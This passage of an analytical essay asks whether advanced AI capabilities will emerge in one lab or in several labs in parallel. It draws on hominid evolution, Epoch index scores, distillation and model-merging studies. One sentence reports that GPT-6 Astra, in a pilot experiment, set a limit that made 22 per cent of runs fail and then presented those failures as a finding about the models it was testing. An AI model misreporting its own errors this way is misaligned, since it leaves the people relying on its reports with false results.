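Even if there is a threshold, several systems could cross it. If two developers are six months apart and the leader crosses in January, the follower will cross in July, unless the leader stops it first or has something the follower cannot obtain. The chimpanzee comparison exaggerates how isolated the first species to cross would have been. Humans and chimpanzees had evolved separately for several million years, but Neanderthals were far closer to us and had brains as large as ours. The Neanderthals' fate is better evidence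 for Yudkowsky and Soares, because Neanderthals seem to have differed only slightly from *H. sapiens*, yet only *H. sapiens* survived. How much of that was due to a difference in intelligence is unknown.

Human intelligence may have been a freak event, in which case the fossils would be weak evidence of how often it arises. Yudkowsky (2013) gives a reason to doubt this, at least for the change from *Australopithecus* to *H. sapiens*. If burglars have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes much longer than that, the few who succeed will have spent about an hour on each lock on average, however much the locks differ in difficulty. If life on Earth had to pass several very unlikely steps, they should likewise lie far apart in time. Complex cells and multicellular life each took around a billion years, so they are plausible candidates. The change from *Australopithecus* to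 *H. sapiens* took only a few million years, which is too short for such a step. Several lineages could therefore have made the same change without extraordinary luck, and at least three did evolve larger brains.

### What was evolution selecting for?

AI Impacts questions whether the gap between humans and their relatives reveals anything about how intelligence scales. Evolution selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, not for physics or engineering, and it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids by that standard. Direct selection for human-like achievements could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. AI developers do select for such achievements directly, so they should pass through many useful intermediate stages, with rivals at each stage.

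Yudkowsky (2013) replies that selection among hominids probably did concentrate on brains, because intelligence decides contests between humans far more often than contests between scorpions. He also uses a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3 per cent and 500,000 individuals, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. Mutations with much smaller benefits mostly disappear. Since brains kept improving, the improvements must have continued to raise fitness by enough to spread.

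The two positions are closer than they look. Yudkowsky thinks a great deal of selection would be enough to explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, even if later mutations achieved no more than earlier ones. If so, chimpanzees fell behind largely because selection did not favor the same changes in their brains. Rival AI developers are all spending heavily to make their systems more capable, so the chimpanzee case is only weak evidence that one developer will leave the others behind.

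Culture may explain more of the gap than brains do. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* quotes a version of this argument. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes passes to the next generation. Once people could teach one another, learning accumulated. On this account, human ability grew suddenly because people began passing on what they learned, which required no sudden improvement in the brain.

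Hanson holds a similar view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that researchers who study human uniqueness trace language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain and find no clear difference in its architecture. He said evidence of an important architectural difference would change his mind. Evans and colleagues extend the idea to institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and in that sense the whole system was more intelligent than he was.

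If culture gave our species its advantage over other early humans, no AI developer can keep that advantage to itself, because every leading developer's language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing. A new way for AI systems to accumulate knowledge could still produce a jump in capability, for example if one developer's agents learned continuously from all their work and pooled the results. That developer's advantage would last only as long as it kept the method and the knowledge private.

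### The analogy feature by feature

The table compares the two cases on the features that seem to matter most. "Coexistence" means that several systems stay at a similar level.

| Feature | Early human species | AI systems | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestry | Common ancestor about 600,000 years ago | Similar designs and training text | Coexistence |
| Directed design | Blind mutation and selection | Engineers aim at known targets | Mostly coexistence |
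| Generation time | About 25 years | Months for a new version, far less for a copy | Neither by itself |
| Competition for resources | Food and territory | Chips, electricity, staff and customers | One survivor |
| Copying between lineages | Interbreeding and perhaps imitation | Published methods and training on rivals' outputs | Coexistence |

The analogy holds best for ancestry. Like Neanderthals and *H. sapiens*, modern chatbots started out closely related, because they descend from a 2017 design and learn mostly from the same human record.

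The comparison is weakest on design, but this difference helps the case for parallel emergence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. In animals that reproduce asexually, a parent and its offspring should resemble each other more than two siblings do. But two AI models adapted from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than either resembled the parent. Developers who work separately thus tend to make the same changes. The study compared the models' published descriptions, such as their licences, languages and tasks, so it shows convergence in what developers want more than in what the models can do.

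Deliberate design can also produce a lone leader. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. One developer might similarly go straight to a new design while its rivals were still making small improvements to the old one.

AI systems have shorter generations than humans, so they can both overtake rivals and catch up with them faster. A beneficial mutation might need 20,000 years to spread through a human population, but a developer can put an improvement into every copy of its model within days. The outcome depends on whether rivals can copy an improvement before the leader uses it to make the next one.

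Competition is the strongest reason to expect a single survivor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI may come to relate to people as an invasive species does to a native one. An invader occupies the same niche as the natives and, unlike a predator with its prey, can survive without them. The paper's argument concerns humans, whose work AI systems are designed to do. Rival AI systems overlap even more with one another, since they need the same chips and serve the same customers. But losing a market is different from extinction, because a developer whose model fails can train another, and customers often have reason to keep a second supplier.

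Copying probably matters most, because both sides of the old debate agree on how it works. Hanson says lineages displace one another when they cannot share. Yudkowsky (2013) says hominids pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. The two sides differed on whether AI projects would be more like species or more like trading nations. A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post thought AI would be harder to copy than a plough or a steam engine, which anyone can inspect, because a developer can keep its code on its own server.

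Developers have since found a way round this called distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without needing to see its code or parameters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says competitors can acquire powerful abilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation, and concluded that the practice had significantly shortened their development times. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies want to protect an American lead, so neither is a neutral judge of how much the copying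 achieved.

Yudkowsky (2013) listed incompatible designs among the conditions for a local takeoff. He thought an AI could relearn the lessons of a large dataset more easily than it could take over another AI's knowledge directly. Distillation makes that obstacle much smaller, because the dataset can consist of the other AI's answers. But rivals can train only on answers they can obtain. If the leader kept its best system for its own research, they would have to rely on published papers, older models and what its former employees remembered.

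## Are the leading AI systems advancing together or one at a time?

In November 2026 the strongest public AI systems came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and scored about the same on one of the broadest measures available. The best Chinese systems were some months behind. None of these systems yet matches the best experts across most kinds of work, and the competitors may not be as close when they reach that level.

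### The gap on a common scale

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark can track the field for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

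Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all three quantities together. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. DeepMind's models are on the index, but Epoch controls it.

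The record on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, a score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. Astra had come out on 3 September (Le Recul, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, 2026), about two months before Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 was only about two months ahead of the trend.

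Its lead was brief. By 17 November, OpenAI had a new version, GPT-6.2 Astra, that roughly tied with it on the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Epoch's 90 per cent ranges usually extend about two or three points either side of a score, so a lead of one or two points may not be real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical model on 4 November, which is probably why Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November. The 14-point trend predates the change.

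The spread is wider across a longer list of developers. The table takes each developer's best model up to 2 August 2026 and shows how long before its release a model from any developer first reached that score. The lags are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | none |
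| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | none |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 6.9 |

Google's short lag dates from February. By August, the company had not released a better model, and its best was almost eight points below the record. Kimi K3's lag could be anywhere from about three months to about seven, depending on where its true score falls within its uncertainty range.

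Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held the record for all but 39 days, when Google held it. OpenAI's lead was slight, though. On 5 February 2026, for example, OpenAI released a model that scored 156.2 and Anthropic released one that scored 155.0, a difference of about a month's progress.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also puts the overall gap since January 2026 at eight points, which at 14 points a year would be almost seven months rather than four. One likely reason for the difference is that records rise in steps. If the leading score jumps from 150 to 153, the lag of a follower that scores 151 is measured from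 the day of the jump, although a smooth trend would have passed 151 some weeks earlier.

### Why the choice of measure changes the answer

On some tests the leaders are far apart. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes this as proof that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible, but notes that it barely improves on Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks and does worse on a few.

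A five-point lead on the index is compatible with a doubled score if the benchmark is steep. Epoch estimates a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and at that slope the formula predicts that a five-point lead would raise a score of 21 per cent to about 43 per cent. Freelance projects may well be steep too, because one bad part can spoil the whole project. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 92.5 per cent of the time, it completes 21 per cent of projects. At 95.7 per cent for each part, it completes 41 per cent.

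Results on Epoch's own work tasks are harder to reconcile with the index. Staff gave models jobs such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65 per cent in October. In November GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though the two were level on the index. A model can meet 65 per cent of the criteria and still fail every task, since Epoch would have sent all of the work back. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

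The order can also reverse from one subject to another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, but found it weak at software engineering.

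Even a new version of the same index can change the result. Le Recul found that many comparisons showed Fable 5.1 beating Astra 66 to 61 on a widely used independent index, but those scores came from an outdated version. Both models scored 53 on the current version.

Estimates of the lag vary just as much. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch's scores put GLM-5.2 seven months behind the leaders. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to reducing the gap to a single number because that hides which abilities the followers lack.

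*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on an index of general capability need not be equal steps in ability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. This weakens any claim that Fable 5.2 was "five points better". Lags are less affected because they depend only on the order of the scores. Stretching part of the scale would not change the date on which a leader first passed a follower's score.

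### Are successive versions small steps or jumps?

Since late 2024, each developer's models have mostly improved in small steps. OpenAI beat its own best score on Epoch's index eight times between December 2024 and April 2026, by an average of 2.4 points, or about two months of progress at the current rate. Anthropic's largest step between February 2025 and June 2026 was five points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The steps are small partly because releases are frequent. At the same rate of improvement, a company that released one model a year would gain about 14 points each time.

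A new system may also improve more in speed than in score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

The clearest jump came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In June 2024 the record on the index was 130. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised it to 136.6 in September, and its o1 model raised it to 142.7 in December. Models without this training had been improving by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the 12.7-point rise would have taken just over two years instead of six months. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a discontinuity of a little over a year and a half, spread over two releases.

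That figure depends on the earlier trend. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, which would reduce the discontinuity to about a year. Either way, it is far smaller than the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found in a few other technologies. The lasting effect was a faster rate of progress. Measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI agents can complete show a similar acceleration of about 40 per cent in October 2024.

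From then until June 2026, every new record added between 0.3 and 3.2 points. Fable 5.2's five-point gain is therefore the largest since o1. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators think Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled. However, a single release is weak evidence of a new trend, and OpenAI matched it within days.

### Why rivals arrive together

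Developers share methods, starting with the transformer, the 2017 Google design that modern chatbots use. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained o1, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published a working recipe for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with the model's parameters. DeepSeek-R1 passed the score of OpenAI's first reasoning models about four months after their release. Google passed o1's score in March 2025, three and a half months after o1 was released. Even when a method is kept secret, rivals can learn from a successful product which line of research is worth funding.

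The leading American companies also train on much the same public text, buy chips from a few suppliers and are increasing their spending at similar rates. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chinese companies have less access to the best chips. One of Huawei's main data centres has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Yet several Chinese models were only four to eight months behind, so equal hardware can't fully explain why the leading systems are so close.

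Staff carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and all eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. In July 2026 the company released a model that scored 150.2, a level OpenAI had reached nine months earlier.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also helps trailing companies stay close to the leader, though developers have begun to build defences against it. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, notes that Fable 5 has a safeguard whose workings Anthropic keeps secret. Distillation does not explain why the lead changes, since a company that only copies will rarely overtake the one it copies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held the record since the start of 2025, so at least these three must be making advances of their own.

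Release dates make the leading AI systems seem to advance more in step than they do. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. No company builds a model in two days to answer a rival, but it can hold back a finished model or rush the final checks so that a competitor doesn't get all the news coverage. Similar test scores are better evidence of parallel progress than close release dates.

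### Simultaneous invention in other fields

Inventors in many fields have reached the same result at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together, and often several people will.

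In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Merton (1961) suggested that discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. He thought many appear to have a single discoverer only because others gave up when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. About a fifth occurred within a single year, but in about a third the discoverers were ten years or more apart, which would be a very long lag in AI.

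Chance could produce much of this pattern. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is close to Merton's counts. But fewer than one apple should have six or more hands on it, and Merton counted eleven discoveries that were made six or more times. Some discoveries therefore seem to have attracted many more searchers than chance would explain.

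AI research resembles those crowded cases. In Price's model, with an average of one hand per apple, 58 per cent of the grasped apples have only one hand on them. With an average of five, only about 3 per cent do. The model leaves out how long each search takes and whether the searchers can see one another, so it gives reason to expect several discoverers but not short gaps between them. AI's history includes both long and short gaps. Researchers worked out backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, several times between 1970 and 1986. Two groups published essentially the same design for a generative model, the variational autoencoder, within weeks of each other around the start of 2014.

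### How separate are the lineages?

Systems from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, random errors would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

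Some of this similarity may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key is mistaken, good models will tend to choose the same "wrong" answer even if they have nothing else in common.

That explanation does not work for open-ended requests, which have no answer key. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

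Researchers have also compared what happens inside the models. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of models on the same set of items, counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours the two models had in common. The overlap rose as models became more capable, even when one was trained on text and the other on images. They proposed that all such models are converging on one picture of the world.

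In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some common measures of similarity between models rise with network size, whether or not the models' representations are alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still matched in which items they placed close together. The models seem to group similar things together without sharing a detailed overall arrangement.

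The leading AI systems are owned and trained separately but have much of their data and methods in common. This makes it more likely that several will become highly capable at around the same time, because an ability that one system gains from common data and methods is probably within reach of the others. It also means that five systems from five companies are less varied than one might expect, so a task that one of them can't do may well be beyond them all.

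### Hidden and temporary leads

Public scores leave out unreleased models. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch has warned that open-weight models may be more than four months behind for this reason. Linford describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008. Secrecy distorts the gap between companies only if they wait different lengths of time to release finished models. If the leader waits six months and the follower waits one, the true lag is five months longer than it appears.

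Some systems have had no close rival for a time. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in March 2016. Rival programs took about a year to reach the level of top professionals, and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat a leading Japanese player in March 2017. ChatGPT had no comparable rival among public products for more than three months after its launch in November 2022. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but had not released it, so ChatGPT's lead was mainly in bringing a product to market.

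GPT-4 is a better example of a lead in ability. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no other company's model matched it on Epoch's index until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. OpenAI's first reasoning models then went unmatched for about four months, and Fable 5.2 for about a week. Scores from 2023 are especially uncertain, and three cases are too few to establish that leads are getting shorter. But GPT-4's lead does show that one company could stay ahead for most of a year even when its rivals already knew the basic design and several had the money to copy it.

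## Does merging trained models produce sudden gains?

Joining two systems could in principle produce a large gain at once. Suppose a task has two parts, such as reading a contract in Japanese and calculating the payments due under it, and a mistake in either part ruins the result. One model gets the reading right 90 per cent of the time but the calculation only 10 per cent. For another model, the figures are reversed. If mistakes in the two parts are independent, each model completes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of these tasks correctly. A model that matched the better of the two on each part would complete 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

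The contrast grows with the number of skills. If a task needs five skills, and each of five models succeeds at a different one 90 per cent of the time and at the rest 10 per cent of the time, a single model completes the task less than once in 10,000 attempts. A merged model that kept every skill at 90 per cent would complete it 59 per cent of the time.

### Would the gain arrive all at once?

The size of the discontinuity depends on what developers did beforehand. Suppose two models have opposite strengths. Over four years, each model's strong skill has risen from 50 to 90 per cent while its weak skill stayed at 10 per cent. On a task that needs both skills, the best single model's success rate has risen from 5 to 9 per cent, or one point a year. If somebody now merges the two for the first time, the rate rises to 81 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which would have taken 72 years at the earlier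 pace.

But developers could have merged the weaker models too. A perfect union would have scored 25 per cent four years ago, then 36, 49 and 64 per cent. If developers had merged them every year, this year's merger would add 17 points, compared with 15 last year. A merger would produce a large jump only if strong, complementary models had gone unmerged for years.

A user can also benefit from both sets of skills without merging the models. If one model reads the contract and the other does the calculation, they again succeed 81 per cent of the time. AI Impacts makes a similar point about uneven skills. People can usually work alongside a new technology before it can replace them, so its strengths come into use early. That makes a sudden leap in those abilities less likely when a machine can finally do every part of a person's job, even though it will probably be far better than people at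 some parts by then.

The objection is weaker if nobody knows how to join the parts, because a new merging method could then deliver years of accumulated gains at once. AI Impacts considers a more general version of this argument, in which a simple and valuable idea brings an enormous advance in one step. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, yet advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare on measures that people care about. It would expect more jumps in AI if a recent advance had produced a substantial jump on a measure that developers were already trying to improve. The clearest recent jump on Epoch AI's index, the arrival of reasoning models, was equal to only one to two years of progress.

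That base rate covers all kinds of technology. Experiments with merged models are more direct evidence.

### How to average two models

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their corresponding parameters. This takes minutes on ordinary processors and needs no training. The models must have the same design, so that their parameters correspond, and both usually need to be further-trained versions of the same earlier model.

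A tiny network shows why. It calculates *x* − *y* from two inputs, *x* and *y*, using two internal units. In model A, unit 1 copies *x*, unit 2 copies *y*, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In model B, unit 1 copies *y*, unit 2 copies *x*, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both models are always right. If their weights are averaged, each unit holds (*x* + *y*)/2, and the output multiplies each unit by the average of 1 and −1, which is zero. The merged model therefore outputs zero for every input.

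The internal units of a large network can likewise end up in almost any order. Models with a common ancestor inherit its order, and further training usually leaves most of it intact. In earlier experiments reviewed in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), researchers could average networks without losing accuracy if the networks had shared the early part of their training, but accuracy could collapse if the networks had trained separately from the start. Some methods rearrange one network's units to match the other's before averaging, which would fix the tiny example completely.

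### Task vectors and conflicting changes

If the models share an ancestor, a developer can work with what each has learned since. The difference between a specialist's parameters and the ancestor's is called a task vector. The merged model is the ancestor plus a weighted sum of these differences:

merged = base + *w*₁(model 1 − base) + *w*₂(model 2 − base) + …

If the weights add up to one, this is a weighted average of the specialists. With larger weights, the merged model keeps more of each specialist's change.

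For example, an ancestor model might have only two parameters, set to (5, 5). Training one copy in mathematics changes them to (7, 5), and training another in Japanese changes them to (5, 8). The task vectors are (+2, 0) and (0, +3). Adding both to the ancestor, each with a weight of one, gives a merged model of (7, 8), which keeps both changes in full. A plain average of the two trained models would give (6, 6.5), which keeps half of each change.

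Suppose instead that training in Japanese had produced (3, 8), a change of (−2, +3). The sum of the changes is then (0, +3), so the merged model is (5, 8). The first parameter is back where it started, although it needed to be 7 for mathematics and 3 for Japanese. Something like this happens in real models. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that adding both the mathematics and coding changes to a 7-billion-parameter model left it worse than the mathematics specialist on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

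Several methods try to reduce such conflicts. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a three-step method. Suppose three specialists changed a parameter by +2, +0.1 and −1. The developer first discards small changes, here the +0.1, as probable noise. The remaining changes add up to a positive number, so the developer keeps only the positive ones and averages them. The result is +2, whereas a plain average of all three would be about +0.4. In a related method called DARE, the developer discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. For example, if the developer discards nine-tenths of the changes, the rest are multiplied by ten.

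Another approach gives more weight to the specialist that depends most on a parameter. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's answers respond to a small change in a parameter. If the mathematics specialist needs the first parameter to be 7 and has a Fisher information of 9, while the Japanese specialist needs 3 and has a Fisher information of 1, the merged value is (9 × 7 + 1 × 3)/10 = 6.6. That is close to what the mathematics specialist needs, but most of the Japanese specialist's change is still lost, because no single value can be both 7 and 3.

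A developer can also search for a good merging recipe by trial and error. Researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, did this in 2024 with an evolutionary algorithm. It generated many recipes, tested the resulting models, then mixed and altered the best recipes to produce the next generation. A recipe could set different weights for different layers of the network, or stack layers from different models.

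Sakana's best-known result closely resembles the contract example. Sakana merged a Japanese model with two models that were good at mathematics in English, then tested the merged model on school mathematics problems in Japanese. The three parents scored about 10, 18 and 30 per cent, and the merged model scored 52 per cent. Merging can therefore produce a large gain over the best parent when the skills are complementary and the task needs both. But GPT-4 already scored about 79 per cent on the same problems, so the merger did not raise the best available score.

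### Does a merged model usually beat its best parent?

"Best parent" can mean the parent with the highest average score across all subjects, or the best parent in each subject. Under the second meaning, the merged model must match the mathematics specialist in mathematics and the coding specialist in coding. Matching every specialist at once would be the perfect union of the opening example.

In 2024, merged models usually performed worse than the specialist models they combined. Yadav and colleagues ran 384 experiments on versions of Google's PaLM 2 with between 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, merging up to eight specialists at a time. When the specialists came from the plain 8-billion-parameter model, a merged model made from two of them kept 66 per cent of their performance on their own tasks, and one made from eight kept only 39 per cent. The figures were 91 and 86 per cent when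 the original model had already learned to follow instructions, and larger models lost less performance in merging.

Merging did better on tasks that none of the specialists had trained for, where merged models generally beat their ancestor. Merged models with more than six specialists and at least 24 billion parameters also beat a single model trained on all the specialists' data. So merging can add some general ability, though the researchers compared merged models only with the ancestor and that single model, not with the best AI system of the time.

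*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested a harder case than merging specialists trained for that purpose. It merged models that other people had published for their own purposes. The study took four ancestor models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected twelve adapted versions of each, and tested random combinations on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only adding task vectors reliably helped. For three of the four ancestors, merging all twelve versions produced a model that scored 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the best single version. For the fourth, the merged model scored 0.6 points lower than the best version.

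Even those gains are partly due to the weakness of the adapted versions that were merged. Fewer than half of them were better than the model they were adapted from. For both Qwen models in the study, the best adapted version scored lower than the original, and the merged model beat the original by less than a point.

A few individual tasks improved much more. One merger of Llama versions gained 13 per cent on a test of physical reasoning, but the same method lowered the average score across all 16 benchmarks, so the jump on that one test did not reflect a general improvement.

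Averaging can preserve nearly all of the specialists' gains when the specialists are compatible. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success, to make specialists from four small models. It then measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the original model survived merging. Mergers of specialists with 8 billion parameters kept 99 per cent of the improvement, and mergers of those with 1.7 billion kept 87 per cent. Mergers of specialists in mathematics, instruction following and database queries kept 97 per cent on average. Mergers of three specialists in similar kinds of agent work kept only 88 per cent, perhaps because their training changed more of the same parameters.

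Xie and colleagues also trained one model on all the subjects together. It recovered between 92 and 104 per cent of the specialists' improvement, about as much as the mergers did. This weakens the case for a jump, because merging mostly reached a level that ordinary training could also reach. Developers train specialists separately largely because several groups can then work at once, and one group can change its methods without disrupting the others.

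### Distilling several specialists into one model

Many developers now combine specialist models through further training. In multi-teacher distillation, a general model (the student) learns from several specialists (its teachers). The simplest version trains the student on the teachers' written answers. In the "on-policy" version, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher for that subject indicates which words were likely at each step.

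The training then reduces the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the student gives a possible next word *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), a common measure of the difference is

Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

Suppose the student has written "3 × 4 =" and gives "12" and "7" a probability of 50 per cent each, while the mathematics teacher gives "12" 99 per cent and "7" one per cent. The difference is about 1.6, and it would be zero if their probabilities matched exactly. Because the student learns from its own attempts, the teacher can correct mistakes that would never appear in the teacher's own answers.

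*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that when the specialists are close enough together, the Fisher-weighted average described above is approximately the model that distillation is meant to produce. When they are further apart, the approximation fails and additional training has to correct a larger error.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested merging on specialists that had moved far from their ancestor. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, they made six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model, using large-scale training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. The ancestor averaged 70.1 points across six subjects, and the specialists, each tested in its own subject, averaged 73.7. Plain averaging recovered 24 per cent of that gain, task vectors 37 per cent and TIES 42 per cent. Distilling the specialists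 into the averaged model recovered 97 per cent, but the final model clearly surpassed only one of them, the specialist in visual perception.

Xie and colleagues recovered 99 per cent by averaging alone, and the contrast with that result matters for the argument about sudden gains. Merging would probably add the most to the specialists that have changed most since their common ancestor, but these are also the hardest to average. Distillation can largely overcome this difficulty. In Liang and colleagues' experiment it took 585 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on the 32 chips they used.

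*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare both kinds of best parent. The researchers made five specialists from a 30-billion-parameter image-and-text model, averaged their changes, and distilled the result for 50 training steps. The table shows scores out of 100. The document specialist was the best single parent.

| Subject | Ancestor | Best single parent | Specialist in the subject | Merged | Merged, then distilled |
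|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 58.3 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Questions about images | 58.2 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
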